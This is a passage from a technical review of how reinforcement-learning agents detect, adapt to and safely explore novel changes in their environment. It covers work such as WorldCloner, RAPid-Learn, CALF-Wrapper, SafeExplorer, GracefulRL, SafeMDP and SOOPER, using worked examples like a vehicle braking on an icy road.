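| New classes of object or action (hard) | 48% | 29% |

Across all nine groups, the correlation between detection rate and win rate is only about 0.17. Nine groups of differing difficulty are too few to rule out a link, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

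The agent's design suggests how it could win without detecting many novelties. Its estimates use current rents and prices, some of which it reads directly from the game state, so they can reflect a changed rent even if the agent never signals a novelty. Some changes may also have hurt the three opponents more than the agent, which would explain why it won more often after certain novelties than in the normal game.

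### Why a description might not have helped

Holder and colleagues found that some agents coped with novelty because their approach did not depend on its details. A description of the novelty helps such an agent little because its performance has barely dropped. This explanation has the most evidence behind it, but it cannot cover every case, since an agent that wins 29% of its games instead of 76% has a lot of room to improve. Gamage and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of robustness in their version of Angry Birds by designing each changed task so that the player has to work with the novelty to solve it, for example by rolling an object up a ramp when gravity pulls upwards.

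The descriptions may also have been too coarse, because they followed the eight-type hierarchy. "Environment" is the correct label for reversed gravity, but it doesn't tell a player how to aim a shot. For classification tasks, DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* defines characterisation as a set of probabilities that an input belongs to a known class, to a newly formed cluster or to neither. These probabilities help to sort inputs but don't indicate how to respond to them.

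Coltrane, a system built by Loyall and colleagues, describes novelties in more detail. It represents a novelty as an edit to a computer program that models how the domain works, and its planner then uses the edited program to choose actions. Loyall and colleagues report that an external evaluation confirmed Coltrane can characterise novelties accurately, but this does not show that the descriptions improved its play.

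The idea that coarse labels were to blame is therefore plausible but untested. A direct test would run the same agent three times: with no description, with the correct type label, and with a full account of the change. SAIL-ON had a partial precedent for this in CONDDA, which has one setting where the system is told when the novelty begins and another where it must work this out itself. Gamage and colleagues also told their learning agents when the change occurred. Holder and colleagues report no test in which evaluators told agents what had changed.

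The recovery measures, NRP and PTI, depend only on task performance, such as games won or images classified correctly. If a description made an agent safer without making it more successful, these measures would not show it. This limitation is not evidence that such a benefit existed.

### WorldCloner: rewriting a rule and practising with it

Some systems use an explicit description of what changed to adapt. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, which combines a neural policy with a list of learned rules. Each rule has a condition on the state, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent stands at the locked door with the yellow key and takes the action "unlock", the door becomes unlocked.

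Conditions on numbers are ranges, such as "column 2 to column 5". When a familiar action has its usual effect in a new place, the program widens the range. When the effect differs from the prediction, the program splits the range around the exception and adds a new rule. One observation is enough for either correction.

After training, WorldCloner stops learning and compares each transition with its rules. It detects a novelty when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions from the same state keep failing. It then resumes learning and uses the corrected rules to simulate the environment, so that the policy can practise without acting in the real one. Balloch and colleagues chose 60% real and 40% simulated experience because the agent did not fully recover with more simulation.

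WorldCloner was tested in eight-by-eight grid worlds against two other agents. The first used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method that doesn't use a world model. WorldCloner's policy is also trained with PPO. The second was DreamerV2, whose policy learns entirely from experience simulated by a neural world model. Both of these agents kept learning throughout because neither could detect a novelty. The table gives the number of steps in the real environment each agent needed to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

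| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner needed 40% to 56% fewer steps than PPO to adapt. But DreamerV2, which has no explicit rules, adapted almost twice as fast as WorldCloner to the new key and about as fast when the lava became deadly. Simulated practice, which both use, may therefore explain much of WorldCloner's gain over PPO. The rules did save computation. With the new key, WorldCloner updated its policy 1.6 million times, compared with 382 million for DreamerV2. However, WorldCloner, like the rule-graph agent for Monopoly, started from named facts, such as each object's type, colour and position, instead of images.

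An agent's model can prevent it from discovering a change, as happened with the safe lava. DreamerV2's world model kept predicting that lava was deadly, so the agent kept avoiding it and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their policies were still slightly random, but even they took more than 25,000 steps to react.

WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single observation, yet it needed about a million steps to recover when the working key changed from yellow to blue. When the yellow key fails, the agent learns only that its old method no longer works. It must explore to discover that the blue key works, and its policy network then needs many more examples before it reliably fetches that key. Correctly describing the failure is therefore only a small part of adapting, which may be another reason why characterisation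 made so little difference in SAIL-ON.

### RAPid-Learn: learning only the missing step

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by finding the step where a plan fails. Its agent starts with a written model of its world and a planner. In a Minecraft-like grid, it plans how to gather wood and rubber and build a pogo stick. After each step, it checks whether the expected effect occurred. If breaking a tree yields no wood, for instance, the agent keeps the rest of the plan and uses reinforcement learning to find a replacement for that step.

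The planner also supplies the reward. The learner receives 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the plan can continue and loses one point for each ordinary step. It loses 350 points if it appears to have solved the problem but has made the final goal unreachable, for example by wasting materials. Once the new skill works, the agent stores it and uses it whenever the same step of the plan fails.

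Goel and colleagues compared several ways of exploring. In the undirected version, the agent tries random actions some of the time. In the guided versions, it favours actions that are new or have just failed, and sometimes begins its search at an unfamiliar object. The two comparison agents learned the whole task in the normal world, then retrained in the changed one. One transferred its policy and value estimates, and the other reused its policy. The table shows the average number of steps to adapt and includes one of the two guided versions.

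| Change | Guided | Undirected | Transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 32,800 | 37,300 | Did not adapt | Did not adapt |
| The agent needs an axe for trees and water for a burning table, and carries both | 4,560 | 6,930 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
| The agent has to fetch an axe to break trees | 1,300 | 1,490 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| The agent has to fetch water for the burning table | 4,400 | 5,120 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
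| Trees yield planks only by scraping | 2,010 | 1,720 | 68,600 | 193,000 |

In the four scenarios where the comparison agents adapted, the faster of them needed 25 to 66 times as many steps as even the undirected version. Guiding exploration towards what was new made much less difference. Every gap between one guided version and the undirected version was smaller than one standard deviation, and the other guided version was slower than the undirected one in three of the five scenarios.

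These results suggest that knowing *where* a plan failed helps a great deal, because the agent can keep everything else it knows. However, they do not isolate the effect of that knowledge, since the comparison agents also lacked a planner and had to relearn a long task. The agents that adapted faster also sometimes succeeded less often afterwards. When the agent had to fetch an axe, the two versions in the table succeeded in 84% to 85% of later episodes, compared with 90% to 92% for the comparison agents.

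RAPid-Learn responds only to novelties that make a step of the plan fail, so it would overlook a new shortcut. Goel and colleagues also tested it only where the agent observes everything relevant and actions have predictable results. On the icy road, the failed step would be "stop before the obstacle". The vehicle could keep its route and relearn only how to brake, but it would need a safe place to practise.

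### Adapting faster without a description

Balloch examined how far an agent can get with no description at all. His thesis compares plain PPO and ten versions of it with added exploration methods on five changes. None of them detects or characterises anything. They differ in how they vary the agent's behaviour, before the change as well as after it. Three of the changes show the pattern, in millions of steps to reach 95% of the best performance:

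| Method | How it explores | Different key | Safe lava becomes deadly | Walker's thigh gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No added method | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | Random noise in the policy network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | Extra reward for visiting varied states | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| ICM | Extra reward for surprising results of its own actions | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

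Balloch concludes that randomness and deliberate variety help most, and that randomness matters especially for continuous movements such as walking. One possible reason is that a walker that moves with some randomness has already tried movements close to those it needs when its thigh is made longer. ICM did poorly even though it rewards the agent for finding surprises. Balloch suggests that an agent using ICM may avoid a novelty that its own actions did not cause.

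The figures need caution because they include only runs in which the agent learned both the old and the new task, and the results often varied widely between runs. The measure also works badly when the change makes the task easier. When the lava becomes safe, six of the eleven methods have the same average, 20,500 steps, with no variation. One of the six, ICM, often missed the shortcut. An agent that keeps to its old route loses no performance, so the measure probably counts it as having adapted immediately.

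NoisyNets needed 36% fewer steps than PPO when the key changed, and WorldCloner needed 56% fewer in its own experiment. The experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but adding noise to the network evidently provides a good part of the benefit without a description of what changed.

Balloch also studied which stored experiences an agent should learn from after a change. An agent like Dreamer keeps a large store of past transitions, most of which come from the old world, and normally samples them at random. An existing method, Curious Replay, favours transitions that the agent has rarely used or predicts badly. Balloch's own method, DOPS (dual objective priority sampling), chooses different data for different parts of the agent:

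- **World model:** 80% of its data comes from Curious Replay and 20% from random sampling, so that it learns about the new world without forgetting the old one.
- **Critic:** this network, which estimates future reward, learns from simulated sequences on which its estimates are most wrong.
- **Policy:** it learns from sequences on which the critic is most accurate, because a misleading critic would push it in the wrong direction.

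When a simulated walker's thigh became shorter, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as random sampling. It was no faster than Curious Replay, although its results varied less over five runs. Both methods use large prediction errors, as many detectors do, but neither needs a threshold or an explanation of what caused the errors.

### Recovering reward is not the same as staying safe

All of these experiments measure how quickly an agent regains its performance. Suppose two vehicles each make 100 trips after a road ices over. One crashes on its first five trips, learns to brake earlier and completes the other 95. The second slows down at the first alarm and arrives too late on five trips while it measures the remaining grip, then completes the other 95 on time. Both succeed on 95% of their trips and would have the same NRP. Outside a simulator, only the second could continue after its first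 failure, because it responded to the alarm and measured the grip.

Of these experiments, the one in which safe lava becomes deadly is the closest to this case. Before the change, the best route to the goal leads through the lava. Afterwards, touching it destroys the agent and ends the episode. An episode in this grid lasts at most 640 steps, so WorldCloner's 1.07 million steps contain at least 1,670 episodes. Balloch and colleagues report the steps and the final reward, which don't show how many of those episodes ended in lava. An agent that avoided lava after one accident could receive the same score as one that was destroyed hundreds of times.

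RAPid-Learn's penalty for making the goal unreachable has a similar limitation. The agent learns to avoid irreversible mistakes by making them, and each one ends the episode and starts a new one. Goel and colleagues note that interactions would cost much more on a real robot. Balloch leaves to future work the problem of learning by safely exploring specific phenomena.

SAIL-ON's military domain did take some account of harm. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scores 1 if it destroys its target without friendly casualties and 0 if it suffers casualties or runs out of time. It scores 0.5 if it detects the novelty and characterises it just well enough to justify aborting the mission, so even a partial description has value. But a casualty scores the same as a missed deadline. An agent that maximises its expected score should go ahead rather than abort whenever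 its chance of success exceeds 50%, even if every failure would kill friendly forces.

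## What should an agent do after an alarm?

After an alarm, an agent could abort its mission, slow down, hand control to a conventional controller or a learned recovery policy, or ask a person. Each of these fallbacks works only under certain conditions.

| Response | Safe when | On the icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent can still stop, and standing still endangers nobody | From 20 m/s, the vehicle needs 200 m |
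| Slow down | There is room to lose speed, and the lower speed restores a safe margin | Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s takes 10 seconds and 150 m |
| Switch to a conventional controller | The controller's assumptions still hold | An emergency brake set for 4 m/s² acts too late |
| Use a learned recovery policy | Its training covered similar states and physics | A policy trained only on dry road may fail |
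| Ask a person | The agent can stay safe until the person answers | At 10 m/s, an eight-second wait uses up 80 m |

Stopping works well for a robot arm. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, keeping the arm still in time could have prevented about three quarters of the drops. On a road, however, a stopped vehicle is an obstacle. A driver doing 20 m/s on ice who first sees it from 100 m away will still hit it at 14 m/s, even with full braking. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) also argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* that stopping or slowing down is not always safe, for example on a highway.

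Asking a person for help also works less well when one novelty affects many agents at once. Suppose each of 100 vehicles needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes one minute. A single operator is then busy for ten minutes an hour on average. If ice forms across the city and all 100 vehicles ask at once, the last one waits 99 minutes. Each vehicle therefore needs a fallback that is safe for the whole wait, and stopping in a traffic lane may not be safe for that long.

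### Two early designs

Lütjens and colleagues avoided switching controllers, because an abrupt switch can make a vehicle's driving uncomfortable and unpredictable. Their simulated vehicle instead kept its distance from whatever was unfamiliar. At each step, it compared 11 short manoeuvres with different headings. Five neural networks predicted the probability that each manoeuvre would end in a collision. Running each network 20 times with random parts switched off gave 100 predictions, and their variance measured the networks' uncertainty. The vehicle chose the manoeuvre with the lowest cost:

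cost = 200 × variance + 25 × average collision probability + 2 × time to goal

Suppose the vehicle can reach its goal in 4 seconds by passing close to a pedestrian, or in 6 by making a detour. The average collision probability is 10% either way. If the variance is 0.001 for both, the penalty is 10.7 for passing close and 14.7 for the detour, so the vehicle passes close. If the pedestrian moves in an unfamiliar way and the variance for passing close rises to 0.04, the penalty for that option rises to 18.5 and the vehicle takes the detour.

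In simulated tests with novel conditions, this vehicle had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty. But the method relies on disagreement between networks, and that disagreement did not change on ice in the braking example. The vehicle might therefore approach a familiar pedestrian too fast on a slippery road, even if it gives an unfamiliar one plenty of room.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did switch controllers, in a task with much less at stake. Their agent, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of streamed video. When network conditions resembled its training, it did better than a simple rule called Buffer-Based. When they differed, it usually did worse, sometimes by a large margin. Rotman and colleagues therefore switched to Buffer-Based when one of three signals showed uncertainty:

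- **Unusual inputs:** recent network speeds differ from those in training.
- **Disagreement about actions:** five separately trained agents prefer different choices.
- **Disagreement about value:** five networks give different estimates of future reward.

A policy can cope with some unusual inputs, so the signals based on disagreement might avoid some needless switches. Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well in training conditions, then found that the choice of signal made a large difference to performance in changed conditions.

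They required several uncertain steps in a row before the switch, three for unusual inputs, so that a single noisy reading wouldn't trigger it. If 5% of ordinary readings looked unusual and the readings were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 8,000 tries. In practice the protection is weaker, because successive readings share most of their data.

The design also depended on a good default, Buffer-Based, which had already performed well across many kinds of network, including conditions that Pensieve had not encountered. Designers who test a fallback only in the policy's training environment have no such evidence that it will work elsewhere.

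### Building a response on the spot

*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) considers novelties that make prepared fallbacks unreliable too. Its method searches for a response during the emergency. It monitors how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image and extrapolates this error a short time ahead. If the forecast stays above a threshold, the method takes control for a fixed number of steps.

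At each of these steps, the agent chooses an action that should slow or, if possible, reverse the rise in reconstruction error. It learns how actions affect the error from the few actions it has tried, using Bayesian optimisation, a search method designed for very little data. In a driving simulator, about 30 measurements were enough to find a response to unfamiliar objects in under two seconds.

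The method assumes that familiar situations are safer. This assumption is reasonable when the unfamiliar thing is an object in the road, because steering away from it makes the image more ordinary. The same assumption could be dangerous with a different anomaly score. If the vehicle on ice acted to reduce its error in predicted deceleration, the quickest way would be to release the brakes.

### Handing control back

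The same problem affects the return to the trained policy. Suppose a fallback takes over when the error in predicted deceleration exceeds 2 m/s² and returns control when the error falls below that threshold. The policy brakes fully on ice, the error reaches 3 m/s², and the fallback takes over. If the fallback brakes only gently, the error drops to zero and the policy regains control. It then brakes fully again, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

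Designers can prevent this with two thresholds. The fallback might start at an error of 2 m/s² and end only after the error has stayed below 0.5 m/s² for ten seconds. It also helps to run the fallback for a minimum time, such as the fixed number of steps that Maguire and colleagues used.

A fallback that only cruises or brakes gently avoids the actions that reveal the novelty, so the alarm stops even if the road is still wet. Before the trained policy takes over again, the vehicle needs positive evidence that grip has returned, such as a normal result from a brief test of full braking.

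### CALF-Wrapper

A newer design limits how often the trained policy can return. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, present CALF-Wrapper, a program that chooses between a trained policy and a fallback at every step. It has no novelty detector. Instead it uses the trained policy's critic, which estimates future reward, and keeps a record of the critic's estimates. The record begins with the estimate for the starting state. At each step, the wrapper follows these rules:

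1. If the agent has reached its goal region, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate exceeds the record by at least a fixed amount ν, the trained policy acts and the estimate becomes the new record.
3. If the estimate is too low, the trained policy may still act, with a probability that shrinks at every step.
4. In all other cases, the fallback acts.

With ν = 2, and leaving out the random choice in rule 3, a run might begin like this:

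| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | −20 | −17 | −16 | −14 | −15 | −11 |
| Record before the step | −20 | −20 | −17 | −17 | −14 | −14 |
| Who acts | Fallback | Trained | Fallback | Trained | Fallback | Trained |

If the estimate can never exceed 0, the record can rise from −20 at most ten times, so rule 2 selects the trained policy at most ten times. Rule 3 also selects it a limited number of times, with an expected number of at most 100 if the probability starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step. Control can still alternate from one step to the next, as in the table, but the trained policy eventually acts for the last time.

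From then on, only the fallback acts. CALF-Wrapper therefore guarantees that if the fallback eventually reaches the goal from every starting state with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so does the combination. The proof requires the critic's estimates to have an upper limit, which designers can impose by capping them.

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks with policies from early, middle and late stages of training. The cautious Guarded setting reached the goal in all 100 trials of every combination of task and policy. With the late-stage policies, it also earned a higher average reward than the fallback alone on all four tasks. Settings that gave the trained policy more control were less reliable. With an early-stage policy, one of them brought a pendulum upright in only 12% of trials, because the fallback had too little time before the episode ended. The basic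 guarantee is only that the agent will eventually reach the goal, with no deadline.

### Reaching a goal and avoiding harm

In one task, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface, and contaminated water lies in between. The fallback steers towards the opening and ignores the contamination. It reached the goal in every trial, but a sample path runs through the contaminated zone. If entering that zone were forbidden, the fallback could satisfy the goal-reaching condition and still break the safety rule.

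A perfect goal-reaching rate can also hide large differences in reward. With an early-stage policy, the Guarded setting always brought the vehicle to the surface, but its average reward fell to −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. The reward penalises distance from the goal and high speeds as well as contamination, so it does not measure harm directly.

Malaniya and colleagues state that their results do not establish collision avoidance or any other safety property. On the icy road, full braking always stops the vehicle eventually, so a guarantee that the vehicle stops would hold even if it first passed the obstacle's position at 17 m/s.

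Other designs aim directly at safety constraints. Malaniya and colleagues compare their wrapper with two of these, the Simplex architecture and shields. Simplex switches to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts a loss of safety, and shields block or replace actions that violate a formal specification. Safety constraints are the right target for a safety-critical agent, but these designs need a certified backup, a model of the environment or both. The certificate or model may be wrong when conditions change, for example if it was based on dry road and the road is now icy.

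### When the novelty also affects the fallback

CALF-Wrapper's guarantee can still hold under some novelties. The proof requires the fallback to reach the goal in the current environment, whether or not that environment matches the one in training. A change that misleads only the trained policy or its critic therefore does not break the guarantee. In tests of a setting without random choices, Malaniya and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 200 times ν to the critic, and the agent still reached the goal in every trial.

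A change that disables the fallback removes the guarantee. In the simulation's units, gravity pulls the underwater vehicle down with a force of 0.5, and its engines can push with a combined force of about 1.1. If flooding tripled its mass, the downward pull would be 1.5, and the vehicle would sink whatever the fallback did. CALF-Wrapper would keep selecting the fallback because it never checks whether the fallback works. None of the published tests changed the physics this way.

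This problem is likely to be common, because a fallback usually shares the agent's brakes, motors and sensors. An emergency brake does not help on ice if it relies on the same tyres. The agent also needs to monitor whether the fallback is working and have another response ready, such as steering into an empty lane.

### When a recovery policy does more harm than none

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an unreliable fallback during training. In its experiments, simulated robots learn to move. When a robot's height or tilt leaves a defined safe region, a separately trained recovery controller takes over and tries to bring the robot back. The region starts small and grows during training. The robots also learn to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

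Daneshmand and colleagues tested a two-legged walker with each of three recovery controllers and with none. They first measured each controller's catch rate, the share of 200 dangerous states from which it saved the walker. Without a recovery controller, the walker would have fallen in about 90% or more of these states.

| Recovery controller | Catch rate | Falls during training | Reward late in training |
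|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37,954 | 848 |
| Good | 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Weaker | 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Weakest | 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The good controller reduced falls by about three quarters compared with having no controller, while the two poor ones roughly tripled them. One of the poor controllers saves 72% of walkers that would otherwise almost certainly fall, but it also took over in states from which the walker might have recovered unaided. The policy never learned to walk, so it kept leaving the safe region and needing rescue. With the weaker controller, the walker fell about every 67 steps, compared with every 211 without one.

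Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery controller's catch rate before training the main policy, because the controller's training reward did not predict how well it would work. The condition that triggers the controller also matters. With an earlier definition of the safe region, 61% of falls came in episodes where the controller never took over, because the walker could collapse without leaving that region.

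A policy trained with a good controller can also come to depend on it. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off the good controller after training, the walker's reward fell from 636 to 260. A walker trained without a controller earned 861 in the same kind of test. A novelty that disabled the recovery controller would leave the agent with a worse policy than if it had trained without one.

On three other simulated robots, SafeExplorer reduced training falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with a standard method. But training the recovery controllers also caused falls, and counting those against a single training run lowers the factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. Reusing the same controller would spread those falls over several training runs.

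All of these experiments tested the recovery controller under the same physics it was trained in, so the 97% catch rate applies only to those conditions. If a slippery floor lowered the rate to 72%, the controller might start causing falls instead of preventing them. The effect could be smaller for a frozen policy, since part of the damage in the experiment came from the walker's failure to learn.

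### Teaching an agent when to fall back

Designers can reward an agent for deciding on its own to fall back, instead of relying on an external trigger. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show why this is difficult. They give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a fixed value c, between 0 and 1, for falling back. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p, so the agent should fall back only when p is less than c.

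They tested this in SafeMaze, where an agent can try to reach a goal within 50 steps or take a clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error. The result depended heavily on c:

| Reward for falling back | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | It almost never fell back |
| 0.2 | It solved some mazes but soon stopped improving |
| 0.3 or more | It always fell back |

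Suppose the agent solves 20% of mazes early in training. With c = 0.4, falling back earns twice as much on average as trying, so the agent tries less often and gets less practice. With c = 0.1, almost any attempt beats falling back, so the agent has little reason to learn caution. A value of c that suits one stage of training may not suit the next, because the success rate p changes as the agent learns.

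An agent that always falls back also finds it hard to change. Standard methods adjust a policy in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much a small change would improve the expected reward. Arora and colleagues prove that this gradient shrinks towards zero as one outcome becomes nearly certain. Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) ln(probability of success) + c ln(1 − probability of error)

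The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the new objective keeps pushing the agent to try. Suppose an agent falls back 99% of the time, succeeds 0.2% and makes an error 0.8%. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per outcome and c = 0.4, the push towards success is 0.0012 under the standard objective and 0.60 under the new one, about 500 times as strong. But the learner estimates this push from sampled attempts, so it still needs an occasional success.

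GracefulRL succeeded more often and made fewer errors in SafeMaze than the alternatives tested. Arora and colleagues also used it to train language models to answer "I don't know" to mathematics problems they could not solve reliably. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

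In both tasks the fallback always worked, because the passage was clear and a model can always output "I don't know". The agent also learned from failures in training when to use the fallback. A driving policy trained this way on dry roads, and fixed after training, would probably not use its fallback on ice, because its observations there would resemble those from training. Designers could give the policy the anomaly score as an extra input, but the policy would learn to use it only if training included changes that raised the score.

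## How can an agent explore a changed world safely?

A fallback can keep an agent out of danger for a while, but the agent has to act and observe the results to learn how the changed world works. Its evidence about which actions are safe, however, comes from the old world. On ice, for example, a vehicle has to brake hard to find out how much grip remains, but its records of safe stops all come from dry roads.

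Safe exploration means acting to gather information while staying within safety constraints. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), it differs from safe reinforcement learning in general because every policy the agent uses while learning must be safe, as well as the final one.

### Average limits and limits at every step

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an ordinary MDP with one or more cost functions added. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

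maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to J_c(π) ≤ ε

Here r_t is the reward at step t, J_c is some measure of the cost c, and ε is the highest value that the designers permit. The choice of J_c determines how strict the constraint is:

| Type of limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ ε |
| Expected average cost | E[(1/T) Σ c_t] ≤ ε |
| Probability of a high total | P(Σ c_t > η) ≤ ε |
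| Every step | c_t ≤ ε for all t |

Suppose a vehicle should stop at least 5 m from an obstacle. A vehicle that always stops 4.5 m away has an average shortfall of 0.5 m. So does a vehicle that keeps the full 5 m nine times and touches the obstacle the tenth time. A limit of 0.5 m on the average shortfall accepts both vehicles, but the same limit on every stop rejects the second. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, note that a policy trained to meet limits at every step also meets average limits, but the reverse does not necessarily hold.

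Methods based on average costs can make violations rarer without stopping them. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate future costs and made it more cautious where it was uncertain. In a task where a simulated car presses buttons among hazards, the average cost per episode was 6.01 with this method and 9.50 for an agent trained without the constraint.

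Designers usually fix safety constraints in advance. According to *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this practice fails when the environment changes. For example, the rule "at 10 m/s, start braking at least 12.5 m before an obstacle" works on a dry road but can be fatal on ice. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, therefore separates lasting goals, such as avoiding collisions, from the concrete constraints that serve them. These constraints can become obsolete, and even when an agent can update them, it may not have time to apply the new ones.

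### Expanding a safe set from the inside

An agent can explore without violations by starting where safety is certain and extending the explored area a little at a time. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent moves among a finite number of states and knows where each action leads, but not which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s) and is safe if that value is at or above a threshold h.

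SafeMDP estimates these values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. For any state, the model gives an estimate μ(s) and an uncertainty σ(s), which is small near past measurements and larger far from them. The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Start safe.** The designers supply a set of states that they know to be safe, and the agent can travel between them without leaving the set.
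2. **Assume the worst.** For each state, the algorithm computes the interval μ(s) ± √β σ(s), where β sets the degree of caution. It treats the lower end, l(s), as the pessimistic safety value.
3. **Use smoothness.** The algorithm assumes that r changes by at most L per unit of distance. A new state s counts as safe if l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ already in the safe set, where d is the distance between them.
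4. **Check the way back.** The agent may enter a new state only if it can reach it from the safe set and return through safe states.
5. **Go to the edge.** Some safe states could add new states to the set if a measurement there turned out well. The agent travels to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path.
6. **Measure and repeat.** The agent updates its estimates and continues until the remaining uncertainty at the edge is small.

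Suppose the threshold is 0, the pessimistic value at the agent's position is 3, and L is 1 per metre. Every place within 3 m is safe. If the agent drives 3 m to the edge and measures a pessimistic value of 2 there, the safe set extends to 5 m from its starting point. If the value is only 0.5, the set extends to 3.5 m.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds, to a chosen precision, all the safe states it can safely reach. It does not discover safe states behind an unsafe barrier.

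SafeMDP was tested in simulation on terrain data from Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the tests used a cautious limit of 25°. The map measured 120 by 70 m and contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater from which the rover could not escape. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. Another that didn't target the edge of the known safe area stayed safe but explored only a small part of the map's safely reachable area. However, the tests used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires, so the guarantee for a whole run does not strictly cover them.

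The rover's world was unknown but did not change, and SafeMDP relies on the world staying the same. It intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so a state once classed as safe stays classed as safe. Suppose damage to a wheel lowers the steepest slope the rover can climb from 30° to 15°. Any 20° slopes already in the safe set would stay there, although the rover could no longer climb them. If new measurements contradicted the old ones, the intersection could be empty, and the algorithm has no step for handling that case.

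The assumption of smoothness can also fail. Suppose designers found that the available deceleration on dry roads never changed by more than 0.1 m/s² per metre. A vehicle that measured 4 m/s² under its wheels would then infer that at least 3 m/s² was available 10 m ahead. If an ice patch begins after 5 m, the true value at 10 m is 1 m/s².

### SOOPER: exploring with a safe policy in reserve

SafeMDP needs a list of states, which is impractical for a robot with many continuous readings. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy instead of a safe set of states. Its method, SOOPER, assumes designers already have a cautious policy, called the prior policy, from a simulator or recorded data. The agent explores with a second, learned policy and switches to the prior policy before the expected cost gets too high.

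At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. The learned policy keeps control as long as

c_{<t} + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t) < d

where c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far, Q is the pessimistic estimate and d is the budget for the episode. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, the learned policy may act if the discounted estimate is 2.5, since the total is 4.5. If the estimate is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the prior policy takes over.

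SOOPER learns a dynamics model and makes its estimate of Q pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. As the agent collects data, the penalty shrinks and the learned policy can act more often. SOOPER trains this policy inside the model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned. This encourages it to find behaviour that is safe and better than the prior policy's. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which leads it to explore.

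Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within budget in every learning episode. They also prove that its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proofs require random noise of a known form, known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can vary, and a model whose uncertainty covers its errors. The prior policy must meet the budget under every dynamics model the designers consider plausible at the start, and must be at least as safe from every state as the best constrained policy.

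In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy under one set of dynamics and let SOOPER learn under another. SOOPER stayed within its cost budget throughout and earned at least as much reward as every other method that did. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car, which started with a prior policy from a simulator and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the prior policy's reward while the measured cost stayed within budget. This test is important evidence because few methods with such guarantees have been tested on hardware.

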